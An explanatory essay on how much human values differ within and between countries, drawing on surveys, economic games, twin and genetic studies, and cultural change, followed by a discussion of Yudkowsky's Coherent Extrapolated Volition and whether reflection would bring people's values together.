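Suppose that a tenth of the variation in some value lies between countries. Country averages would then typically be $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32 standard deviations, from the world average. Two randomly chosen countries would differ by about 0.36 standard deviations on average, and two randomly chosen people from the same country by about 1.07. Nationality would therefore be a poor guide to how much a person cares about security or benevolence, much as breed is a poor guide to how easily a dog is provoked.

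People disagree far more about specific questions than about general values. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 94% of Swedes but only 7% of Nigerians said society should accept homosexuality. Most people in both countries could still put benevolence first, because people who value it can disagree about what is good for someone. So general questionnaires probably understate how much people disagree in practice. But specific questions can overstate how much their ultimate values differ, since some answers depend on beliefs about what God commands or what harms children.

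### Sharing money and judging accidents

Questionnaires also depend on what people are willing to say about themselves. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005) instead had people in fifteen small-scale societies play economic games for real money, often a day's wage or more. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum. The other player accepts or refuses, and if they refuse, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. People did not generally play this way in any of the fifteen societies.

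Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga, who farm small plots in the Peruvian Amazon, to a little under 60% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. Henrich and his colleagues pointed out that accepting a large gift in those societies creates an obligation to repay it, whereas Machiguenga families seldom depend on people outside the family. In Lamalera, whaling crews must divide every catch by elaborate rules.

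Across the fifteen societies, people offered more where they bought and sold more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. A person's own wealth, age or sex did not consistently explain their offers. The samples were often only a few dozen pairs. Players may also have treated the anonymous game like a familiar local exchange, which would make it a weaker measure of generosity but would show how much custom shapes what people consider fair.

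H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) found comparable variation in moral judgement. They told 322 people stories about theft, physical harm, poisoning a water supply and breaking a food taboo, and varied whether the act was deliberate. The participants came from eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. People in all ten places took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but people in Los Angeles gave them much more weight than people on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Poisoning was among the offences for which intentions mattered least.

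Yasawans have a norm against speculating about what other people are thinking. Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) confirmed that Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. But after a short exercise in thinking about thoughts instead of actions, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. This suggests that Yasawans can reason about intentions, and that the difference lies in what people normally attend to.

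### What twin studies of values show

People within every country differ widely in their values, and twin studies estimate how much of that variation is genetic. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of personal values. They sorted Schwartz's values into four broad groups: concern for others, concern for one's own status, openness to change, and preserving security and tradition. Most heritability estimates in this literature fall between about a quarter and a half. Growing up in the same home usually accounts for little of the variation.

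Kandler and colleagues (2016) compared the values of 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 with those of 388 mothers and 249 fathers. They found that children resembled their parents mainly because they shared genes, but that the largest source of variation was environmental influence that family members did not share. This category includes friends, teachers, accidents and illness, but also careless answers to the questionnaire and random changes in a child's answers from one week to the next.

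Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel after earlier research had found that values differ before adolescence. Political attitudes develop later. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found that home and other environments explained differences in young people's political attitudes until about the age of 20, and that genetic differences became important only once people had left home. Alleles that affect an attitude may make little difference until people are older or more independent of their parents.

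These figures describe differences within the population studied, not how much of one person's benevolence comes from genes. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer warns against treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity that researchers only need to measure more accurately.

Twin studies are especially poor at detecting the effects of a national culture. Both twins usually grow up under the same laws, with the same language and much the same television. If a government persuaded all its citizens to value equality a little more, the average would rise but the twin correlations would stay the same. A country's culture can therefore have a large effect on values even when the shared home has a negligible one.

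Twin studies can also underestimate or overestimate heritability for technical reasons. Spouses tend to agree about politics, and if this is partly genetic, fraternal twins share more than the usual 50% of the relevant alleles. Researchers who ignore this will underestimate heritability and overestimate the effect of the home. An overestimate is evident if identical twins correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins at 0.18, because doubling the difference gives a heritability of 54%, which is higher than the identical twins' correlation allows. Such a result can mean that alleles act in combination, since only identical twins share whole combinations, or that identical twins influence each other more.

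### Personality and DNA

Geneticists have done far less GWAS research on Schwartz's values than on personality. Most of the personality research uses the *Big Five*: extraversion, agreeableness (such as compassion and trust), conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. In *Personality Genomics*, Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) put twin and family estimates of heritability for personality traits at about 30 to 60%. A meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people, cited in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, found an average of about 40%.

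The newest GWAS, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), combined data from 46 groups of participants, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people per trait. The researchers identified 1,260 variants associated with personality, 824 of them new. Common variants together accounted for 4.8 to 9.3% of the variation in the measures, or 9.3 to 13.3% with questionnaires of typical reliability.

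These figures are well below the twin estimates, partly because they measure something different. A GWAS like this one estimates the total effect of common variants, assuming their effects add up. It misses most rare variants, larger rearrangements of DNA and combinations of alleles whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Twin estimates can include all of these, along with some interactions between genes and the home. Researchers don't yet know how much of the gap each explains.

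Individual genetic variants have tiny effects on personality. In the 2025 preprint *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, the typical allele among those most clearly associated with extraversion changed it by 0.009 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 50.35th. Among people of European ancestry outside the original sample, polygenic scores explained from 1.0% (agreeableness) to 3.6% (extraversion) of the variation in personality traits.

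These associations are small, but they look more trustworthy than those for schooling, about half of which disappeared in comparisons between siblings. A within-family GWAS of up to 50,725 people found that the family environment had hardly distorted the results for personality. Spouses' genetic scores for these traits barely correlated, which removes another source of error. Alleles therefore very probably influence how sociable or anxious their carriers are.

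The implications for values are less clear. Other research has found that agreeable people tend to rank benevolence highly and open people value self-direction, but neuroticism has little connection with any of Schwartz's values. Suppose agreeableness correlates with benevolence at 0.5. A genetic score that explains 1% of the variation in agreeableness correlates with it at 0.1. If the score were related to benevolence only through agreeableness, it would correlate with benevolence at 0.05 and explain 0.25% of the variation.

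Agreeableness is probably also the Big Five trait closest to moral concern, and its genetics were the least consistent from place to place. In the preprint, the average genetic correlation between four groups of Western countries was 0.65 for agreeableness and 0.99 for neuroticism. A correlation below one means that some alleles have different effects, or that people in different countries answer questions about kindness differently. The study included some people of African ancestry, but most of its data came from people of European ancestry, so it gives little information about genetic influences on personality in most of the world.

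### Values change faster than genes

Repeated surveys show how quickly a society's values can change. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave between 1981 and 2022. Values became more similar among countries in the same region but diverged worldwide, especially on questions about tolerance and self-expression. Acceptance of homosexuality, divorce, abortion and euthanasia rose much more in high-income Western countries than in most others.

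Wealth explains only part of this. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a news summary of the study, compares Canada and Hong Kong, whose wealth per person grew by similar amounts between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Teaching children to work hard became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong. These changes took less than one human generation, so a genetic explanation is not credible.

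The breeder's equation shows how bad the fit would be. According to Gallup, support for legal same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. If people differ in acceptance along a bell curve, and support it once they pass some fixed point, the average rose by about 1.17 standard deviations. With a heritability of 40%, the parents of a single generation would have had to be

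$$S = \frac{1.17}{0.40} \approx 2.9$$

standard deviations more accepting than average. That would require only the most accepting one person in 200 to have had children. Moreover, many of the people who answered in 2023 were already adults in 1996, and no amount of selection can change the mind of someone who has already been born.

Genes can still influence values that change quickly. If everyone became more accepting by the same amount, the most accepting people would still be the most accepting, and heritability would not change. Genes could also influence who changes first, for instance because people high in openness adopt new ideas sooner. And genetic differences that arose over thousands of years could coexist with rapid cultural change. But the recent change itself happened too fast for genes to explain it. Its speed also makes present-day gaps between countries harder to interpret,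 because their size changes from decade to decade.

Germany is a better comparison than most because its division after 1945 separated people with much the same ancestry. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people. The difference was already shrinking, and they estimated that it would disappear within 20 to 40 years. So about four decades under different governments were enough to produce a substantial difference in political values.

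### What migrants' children inherit

Migration also separates ancestry from surroundings. If values depended mainly on genes, the descendants of migrants who married among themselves should keep the old country's values. Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli (2019) followed several generations of descendants of European immigrants in the United States. Attitudes to cooperation, redistribution of wealth, premarital sex and children's independence moved towards the American average quite quickly. Deep religious beliefs, political orientation and some family values moved much more slowly.

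If the values of migrants' descendants quickly converge with those of other Americans, that counts against a genetic explanation. Alleles don't fade over three generations if people marry within the group, although marriage with other Americans would reduce any genetic difference. But persistent differences in values are not good evidence for genes, because migrants raise their children as well as passing on their DNA. Many studies stop at the second generation, and Giavazzi and his colleagues found that values seemed less persistent when they included later generations.

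The same ambiguity affects one cultural explanation of why societies differ. Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad, Jonathan Beauchamp and Joseph Henrich (2019) argued that the medieval Western Church changed European psychology by changing the family. From about the sixth century, the Church discouraged or banned marriage between cousins, and it eventually extended the ban to sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy. In their theory, these rules broke up clans and made people depend more on strangers, which made them more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of people outside the family.

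"The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation" (2019) estimated how long each population had lived under the Western Church before 1500 and how strong its traditional kinship ties were. Populations with longer exposure had weaker kinship ties, and across countries both were associated with more individualism, less conformity and more trust in strangers. The same pattern appeared among regions within Europe, and among people who grew up in the same European country but whose parents had immigrated from different ones. Henrich's book *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020) also reports that in Italian provinces where cousin marriage had been more common, people donated less blood, which goes to strangers.

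The theory rests on a known historical cause and a plausible mechanism, and several kinds of data fit it. But towns, universities and kingdoms spread over much of the same territory as the Church, so it is hard to separate their effects from the Church's. Neighbouring regions also resemble one another for many reasons, so data from hundreds of European regions provide far fewer than hundreds of independent tests.

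The speed of change is weaker evidence against a genetic explanation here than it is for Canada. A thousand years is about 36 generations. In that time, selection as weak as in the earlier example of a state that kills its most aggressive people could shift an average by about 0.4 standard deviations. So selection could in principle have contributed to differences that developed over the Middle Ages. Studying the children of immigrants doesn't settle whether it did, because they inherit both their parents' alleles and their parents' customs. Children adopted from abroad would be more informative, because they inherit the alleles of one society and grow up in another. However, nobody has shown that selection for trust or individualism took place, whereas the Church's marriage rules are documented.

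### How genes could affect values

Genes make proteins, so they are unlikely to encode kindness or conservatism directly. They can more plausibly affect how strong a drive is, how easily something frightens a person, or how rewarding company feels. Infants and toddlers have no political opinions, but they already differ widely in activity level and in their social and emotional development, as Hollowell, Gui and colleagues note in *Genome-wide association studies of infant and toddler temperament*.

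The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described this route in a comment on *The heritability of human values*. He thinks of the brain as a system that learns by reward, and supposes that genes make the same experience more rewarding for some people than for others. His example is Alice, who has an inborn leaning towards authoritarian ideas but hears none as a child, so she doesn't become authoritarian then. As an adult she meets many people and reads many arguments, and she is more likely to find the authoritarian ones appealing. This would explain why genetic influence on political attitudes appears late, although Byrnes says he doesn't know what kind of reward could produce such a leaning.

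The same temperament could lead to opposite beliefs in different places. Someone with a strong need for approval might become a devout Catholic in one village and a committed communist in another. Twin studies in either village could find that conformity is heritable, but they would not find an allele for Catholicism or communism.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made a more radical argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). A child learns the concept of death from experience, and the brain stores it in neurons whose position varies from person to person. The genes that lay down the brain's basic wiring cannot encode that position in advance, so they cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Turner compared this to an engineer who wants a machine to value trees but cannot know, before training it, which part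 of its network will represent trees.

Turner drew the same conclusion about thoughts of cheating on a partner, seeking power or helping one's family. By contrast, genes could wire up a crude detector for cute faces where nerves from the eye reach the brain, because those places are predictable, and connect it to reward. He also rejected the idea that people care about others because everyone stores the concept of a person in roughly the same place and a circuit is wired to it. People blind from birth use many brain areas differently and still care about other people.

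The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had worked with Penke on why personality differences persist, replied to Turner in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He argued that genes do not have to locate a finished trait, because variants that happen to build a better one spread. He said Turner's argument would also rule out the evolution of a spine or a retina. He added that political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable, which he thought incompatible with the idea that human values come from a few crude rewards everyone shares.

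Miller is right that values are heritable, but this doesn't refute the theory Turner developed with Quintin Pope, which is about how genes influence values. Unlike a spine, which grows regardless of what its owner learns, the concept of death doesn't exist in the brain until someone learns it. Heritability shows that genes make a difference at some point, and genetic differences in rewards would be enough to make values heritable. Pope replied that he would guess genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values.

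Turner's critics made a better objection in the comments on his essay. Animals sought food and avoided danger long before they could learn abstract concepts, and they already had circuits for controlling hunger, fear and other bodily states. When learning evolved, it built on those circuits. A person who learns what a gun is also learns that an armed stranger makes the heart race, so the new concept becomes connected to the old fear. Because this connection is learned, genes don't have to specify where in the brain the concept of a gun is.

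Another commenter gave the example of a newly hatched chick, which follows the first large moving thing it sees nearby. This is nearly always its mother, and the chick soon learns to recognise her. The inborn rule needs no concept of a mother, and it fails when the first thing the chick sees is a human or a glider. Turner answered that this rule works through the senses, so it doesn't show that genes can reach an abstract concept. But the example does show that genes can reliably lead an animal to value something they don't specify, as long as the animal grows up in a normal environment.

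Fear of snakes may work the same way. A commenter on *Heritability*, an essay by Byrnes, described research suggesting that people are born with a tendency to notice snakes rather than a fear of them. Someone who keeps noticing snakes has more chances to learn that they are dangerous. A slight genetic difference in attention could then make one child more likely than another to develop the fear, though a child who grew up among tame snakes might never develop it.

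## Would a shared psychology give humanity one set of values?

The surveys and twin studies suggest that people with the same kind of brain and the same basic rewards can still come to value different things. It is less clear whether they would still disagree if they knew the same facts and had longer to think. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want under such conditions and act on that, rather than on moral principles its programmers had chosen.

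### What the AI would work out

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want Fred's *volition*. Extrapolating a volition means predicting what someone would want after a change, which could be as small as looking inside the boxes or much larger.

In CEV, the AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It also predicts how they would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", rather than considering each person in isolation.

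A person's wish to be better can change what he wants as well as correct his mistakes. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred plans to kill Steve and says that someone has to stop Steve from hurting people, but in fact Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI would not treat the killing as something he wants. This result depends on Fred's own ideals, and the AI might reach a different one for a man who was proud of his hatred.

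Yudkowsky named three things that make a prediction less trustworthy. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only while they don't have one. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when small accidents would lead Fred to very different conclusions, so there is no single answer to what he would want.

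A wish is *coherent* when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it and few strongly object. Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing strength against numbers, but he wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecake but shouldn't press them to fill their lives with it.

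Where people's wishes conflict, the AI would therefore mostly hold back. It would leave options open when the future depends on choices humanity has not yet made. If its predictions became too chaotic, it would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Yudkowsky insisted that it should never force volitions to agree, and accepted that humanity might not want anything in this sense.

Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky changed his mind and came to see CEV as a starting point for choosing a better system. He thought that a requirement to compromise could make a bad starting design too hard to replace. A strong enough agreement might therefore rewrite everything, including any protection for minorities. He worried that if only 20% of people turned out to care about kindness or fairness, the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and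 torture them, or might vote to exclude the 20% from the process.

He called this a real possibility but refused to rule it out in the code, because programmers who wrote in their own answer would be taking over the world. They could still decline to switch the system on, and they could appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no.

### Does CEV depend on psychological unity?

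The 2004 essay uses shared human psychology mainly to explain why programmers can't give an AI a short list of commandments. People interpret any commandment through hundreds of shared drives that they rarely notice. A machine without those drives could follow a commandment literally, with disastrous results. This is a good reason to take values from human minds, but it doesn't show that those minds would agree.

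Yudkowsky had mostly other reasons for expecting agreement. One was that people often disagree because they believe different things, reason badly or act on impulses they would rather not have, and extrapolation should reduce all of these. He also thought that hatred cancels out when people's wishes are combined, while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. He thought it looked culturally universal that most people want to be better than they are, but he described his reasoning on this point as worthless.

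Hatred cancels out only between groups of about equal strength. In a case close to the one that worried him, 80% of people hate the other 20%, who hate them back just as much. The larger group's hostility then outweighs the smaller group's by four to one.

Yudkowsky gave psychological unity a larger role in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), where he called it the "obvious reason for hope" that the values of people without brain damage overlap. He also mentioned the intuitions about symmetry and simplicity that people use in moral arguments. For example, if three people find a pie, all of them will think of giving each person a third. He wrote that when two people argue about what is right, each is estimating what they would believe if they knew every fact and had a million years to think. Those conclusions might be much closer to each other than the two people's present opinions are, but he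 conceded that they might not be.

He also warned that year that how much people disagree about morality now is poor evidence of how much they would disagree in the end. A fact or argument nobody has yet heard might resolve the disagreement. More knowledge could also end an apparent agreement. For example, two people might oppose a war, one because she thinks killing is wrong and the other because he thinks his side will lose. If he learns that his side will win, they will no longer agree.

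CEV therefore does not depend on psychological unity, since it can stop if it finds no agreement. But a system that stops helps nobody, so CEV is useful only if people agree about something. How much they must agree depends on what the system is meant to do. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to them. Very different people could agree to prevent extinction, but they would have to agree on far more to design a society.

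### From the same machinery to the same values

The argument for a single set of human values is roughly that everyone has nearly the same mental mechanisms, and that these mechanisms produce people's values and their responses to moral arguments. On this view, if everyone knew the same facts and heard the same arguments, they would all end up with the same values.

To see where this can fail, we can write a person's values after reflection as

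$$v = f(\theta, h, i, K)$$

Here $f$ is the mental machinery that everyone shares, $\theta$ is the strength of each of the person's motives, $h$ is their past experience, $i$ is their position (whose child or neighbour they are), and $K$ is the facts and arguments they know. Psychological unity makes $f$ the same for everyone, and reflection makes $K$ the same. People will agree only if differences in $\theta$, $h$ and $i$ have no effect, or if reflection removes those differences.

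Experience can have a lasting effect. Children with the same capacity for language learn Finnish in Helsinki and Tamil in Chennai, and thinking about Finnish doesn't turn it into Tamil. Values may be less arbitrary than languages, since people give reasons for them, but one of Yudkowsky's own examples suggests a similar problem. He imagined educating Fred for years, until Fred could write the code for a safe AI, and remarked that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs. These Freds have the same genes and childhood. If one man could reach different answers, a common brain design can hardly guarantee that billions of people would agree.

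People can also differ in the strength of their motives even when they know the same facts. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), a commenter who avoided steak asked whether facts about the brains of cattle could persuade people who eat it to agree with him. Another replied that they accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. Neither had unlimited time to reflect, but more biology apparently would not have resolved their disagreement.

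The population differences that Sotala's essay proposed would mostly be differences in $\theta$. Such differences between neighbours would affect agreement in the same way, and there is much better evidence for them.

People who were the same in every other respect could still conflict because they were in different positions. Two mothers may each want their own daughter to win a race. Even if they love their daughters equally and know everything about running, only one can get her wish. A commenter under *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* described two nations that each regard the other as subhuman, and argued that this shows unity, because both divide the world into "us" and "them" in the same way. That seems right, but this similarity would not stop them from fighting.

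Requiring coherence would filter out many self-centred wishes. If 1,000 parents each have a child in the race, each child's victory has one supporter and 999 opponents, but all 1,000 can support a fair start. Yudkowsky thought that humans have an instinct to put moral claims in general terms, since a man who only repeats that he wants the whole pie persuades nobody. When people reason from a general rule, $i$ matters less. But a parent who accepts that the race should be fair still hopes their child will win, so a system that kept only the wishes everyone shares would leave out much of what matters most to each person.

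Temperament could also affect how people reflect. Another commenter on Sotala's essay thought that people with Asperger's syndrome, now diagnosed as a form of autism, were more drawn to consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. Someone else replied that they were probably drawn to consistent systems in general and willing to ignore intuitions that conflict with them. None of the commenters offered data. Still, when a principle clashes with a strong intuition, people differ in whether they give up the principle or the intuition, so more thinking could move them further apart. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people in the way they would want it to, which respects this difference but doesn't remove it.

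### How large are human differences?

Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, went further than Sotala in rejecting the idea of common values in a 2010 post titled "Human values differ as much as values can differ". The title can't be literally true, because hardly anyone wants to turn the universe into paperclips, LessWrong's usual example of an alien goal. It is closer to the truth about conflict, since two people who each want to be the only ruler of a country can't both get what they want, however similar their minds are.

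Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, made a more practical objection in "Under-acknowledged Value Differences" (2012). He noticed that people on LessWrong discussed politics and gender as though one solution were best for everyone and rational debate would find it. Sometimes one solution is better for men and another for women, and selfish people will then disagree even if they accept the same facts. Such disputes require bargaining, in which each side can benefit from misleading the other. A machine that treated every disagreement as a mistake might "correct" someone who was only defending their own interests.

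Stuart Armstrong, in "CEV: coherence versus extrapolation" (2014), argued that coherence and extrapolation, the two halves of CEV, conflict with each other. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may be equally polite, and their ideologies have little bearing on how they treat people from day to day. Their ideologies have more bearing on how they vote, and the most on how they would redesign the universe if they had the power. On this view, people are most alike in everyday choices and least alike in the remote ones that extrapolation emphasizes. Armstrong suggested first finding out what people agree on and then extrapolating.

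One reply is that ideologies depend on beliefs about God, history or economics, which extrapolation would correct. In *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a defender of CEV considers a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter. Their ideal worlds differ, but the defender expects their extrapolated volitions to agree, on the grounds that Catholicism is false and a mind that reflected on it properly would give it up. Reflection may well settle some religious questions, but a Catholic would expect it to settle this one in favour of Catholicism. Yudkowsky similarly imagined careful al-Qaeda programmers who hoped that enough extrapolation would lead everyone to Islam. Because people with incompatible beliefs can each expect everyone else to come round, that expectation is weak evidence that others will.

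The more general reply is that human differences are tiny compared with the range of possible minds. This is true, and it matters when the alternative to human values is something no human wants. Suppose that Ana gives friendship a weight of 0.51 and achievement a weight of 0.49, that Ben does the reverse, and that each good grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it. Ana would ideally devote all resources to friendship, and Ben would devote them all to achievement. Their plans are opposites, yet each values the other's ideal future 96% as much as their own. Both value a universe of paperclips at zero, so they would be foolish to fight over whose plan to follow if fighting made that universe more likely.

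The comparison is less reassuring when people differ more. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each would find the other's ideal only a quarter as good as their own. The weight one person gives to another's value could even be negative. If one person wants sinners to suffer forever and another thinks this would be an atrocity, the second might well prefer the paperclips to the first person's ideal.

The range of possible minds also can't help decide between two human views. Z. M. Davis, commenting under *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, pointed out that anything all humans share is irrelevant to a moral dispute between them. Telling someone that her view is contrary to human nature makes little sense, because if it were, no human could hold it.

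### What could reflection change?

Suppose that Maria and Tom, two teachers, discover that their friend Paul has altered his pupils' exam marks, which cost some other children their university places. Maria and Tom agree on all the facts, including what will happen if they report him. By temperament Maria gives loyalty a weight of 0.6 and fairness 0.4, and Tom does the reverse. If both score the harm that each choice does to loyalty and to fairness in the same way, their totals are:

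| Choice | Harm to loyalty | Harm to fairness | Total for Maria | Total for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report Paul | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Persuade Paul to confess | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Maria will stay silent and Tom will report Paul if they think of only the first two choices, but both will prefer the third if they think longer and come up with it. So reflection can lead people to agree on what to do without making their values any more alike.

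If the choice is between reporting a friend and staying silent, Maria reports when the harm to fairness is more than 1.5 times the harm to loyalty, and Tom reports when it is more than about 0.67 times. They disagree only when the ratio is between those two numbers. If Paul had cheated twice as many children and the harm to fairness were 10, Maria would report him too. If their weights were 0.51 and 0.49, they would disagree only when the two harms were within about 4% of each other. A slight difference in temperament, from genes or anything else, would mostly affect near ties.

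Reflection might also change how much weight they give each value. Maria could ask whether she would accept another teacher's silence if her own daughter had lost a place. If she wouldn't, she has found an inconsistency and may come to give fairness more weight. She might also wish she were less partial to her friends, as Fred wished he hated less, and CEV would take that wish into account. Tom might wish he were warmer. Years of conversation might bring their views closer, or they might each spend those years with people who already agree with them.

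Maria might even learn that with a few different alleles she would have had Tom's weights. This could make her less sure of her own, but it should make Tom equally unsure, because his weights have causes too. Neither a genetic origin nor a childhood one shows that a value is mistaken. If Maria has considered all this and still thinks that friends deserve the loyalty she gives them, she may have nothing further to discover.

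Yudkowsky wrote *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* in answer to the philosopher Richard Chappell, who thought Yudkowsky's theory couldn't explain how people disagree about morality. If Bob's claim that abortion is wrong only reports what Bob's own morality forbids, Sally doesn't contradict him by saying that it isn't wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Bob can be wrong about his own morality. Bob might have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, be confused about consciousness, or still be influenced by a religious upbringing that he no longer considers a good reason for anything. Since people misjudge their own values so easily, Yudkowsky thought Bob and Sally should assume they are asking the same question until they have strong evidence that they aren't.

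Yudkowsky allowed that Bob and Sally might differ in a way that no argument could resolve. They would then mean different things by "wrong", so they would not really be disagreeing. He thought it extreme to say this of another human being. He argued that even a psychopath shares everyone else's moral framework if he would, when fully informed, take a pill that made him care about people.

Some commenters doubted that the pill would show this. One suspected that many ordinary people would take a pill to become psychopaths if the social consequences were small. Another asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that he would want a pill to change his orientation if he were fully informed. This seems a fair warning, since it is easy to call an uncommon trait a defect. Maria's present values would give her no reason to take a pill that gave her Tom's temperament.

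### Would fully rational people agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that to call an act right is to say that all fully rational people would want it done. By "fully rational" he meant having every relevant true belief, no false ones, and desires that fit together after careful thought. On this view, there are no moral facts if such people would not agree. Smith was hopeful that they would, because moral argument has already produced wide agreement on questions such as slavery. Chappell similarly replied to Yudkowsky that morality by its nature involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents.

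It is hard to know how much weight to give the example of slavery, because wars and laws helped to end it, and people choose it since the argument is over. Smith's condition is also much stricter than what CEV requires, because it applies to every rational being. Yudkowsky thought no argument would move a mind that wanted only paperclips. If he was right, Smith's theory implies that nothing is right or wrong, however closely humans agree. Psychological unity supports only the more modest hope that humans would converge.

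John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008), in "How to Argue about Disagreement", looked for real moral disagreements that ignorance, bias or bad reasoning could not explain. Their main example was research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honour in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen had sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to a crime. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in public of sleeping with his fiancée. Employers in the South and West answered this letter more sympathetically than northern employers did. There was no such difference when the crime was car theft.

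Doris and Plakias could find no factual mistake that would explain the result, since southerners and northerners both know what an insult is. They concluded that some moral disagreement would probably persist even under ideal conditions. But the two groups could still disagree about the facts. Southerners may believe that a man who ignores an insult invites worse treatment, which could well have been true where there was little law. The case is fairly good evidence that some disagreements survive ordinary discussion, but much weaker evidence about what would survive a million years of thought. Nisbett and Cohen traced the difference to a history of herding and weak law enforcement, so if the difference is permanent, it is an example of lasting moral disagreement that doesn't require any genetic difference.

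### What would a genetic difference in values mean?

No one has shown that selection led one population to give loyalty more weight than another does, with a difference that would survive reflection. If researchers did show this, philosophers would interpret it according to what they think morality is.

*Moral realists* believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone values. They would conclude from the discovery that at least one of the populations was mistaken about loyalty, much as a colour-blind person can be mistaken about a traffic light. The discovery wouldn't change what is right, but it would give people less reason to trust their intuitions about it. CEV leaves room for this view. Yudkowsky wrote that if some moral argument would convince every open-minded human, extrapolation would find it, though he didn't expect that to happen.

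Sharon Street (2006) argued, in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value", that evolution already poses a problem for realists. Selection has strongly influenced what people value, for instance by making parents care about their children. If selection did this without regard to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human values were correct. If realists answer that selection favoured people who could see the truth, they are offering a scientific explanation, and it is worse than the usual one, which is that caring for children spreads because the children survive, whether or not parents ought to care for them.

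Street's argument doesn't require any recent selection or any difference between populations. Charles Darwin remarked that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. These women could all have the same psychology and agree completely. So psychological unity doesn't help the realist much, because a whole species can share a mistake. Realists can reply that reasoning takes people well beyond what selection favoured, as it has in mathematics. But mathematicians can check their results with proofs, and it is much less clear how people could check their answers in a dispute about loyalty.

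*Relativists* hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a society. They would say that each population was right by its own standards, as they already say about cultural differences. A genetic cause might make the standards harder to change, but it wouldn't make them more valid. Relativism also doesn't imply that everyone should tolerate everyone else's standards, because tolerance is a value that not everyone holds.

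For *constructivists*, moral truths follow from the point of view of someone who already values things and has to decide how to act. Some, such as Christine Korsgaard, follow Kant in thinking that anyone who reasons consistently must accept certain principles, including respect for other people, so on their view genetic differences in temperament could not change those principles. Street, also a constructivist, thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on the values the person starts with. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything would have no reason to stop. On her view, if a genetic difference in values survived reflection, the two populations would have different reasons for acting.

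Like Street's position, CEV starts from what people value and asks where reflection would take them. But in *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky uses "right" for one fixed standard, roughly the one implied by his present values and the arguments that would move him. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong. By the same reasoning, if another population's standard differed from his, its members would be following something else rather than making a mistake about what is "right" in his sense. Chappell thought that people with different standards can still disagree about what is right, even if no argument would ever move them, and he considered it a significant weakness of Yudkowsky's theory that it implies they can't.

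## What should a system that learns values from people aim at?

Companies that make chatbots already train them on people's judgements, and those judgements often conflict. So these companies, unlike philosophers, can't leave open whether people with different standards really disagree about what is right.

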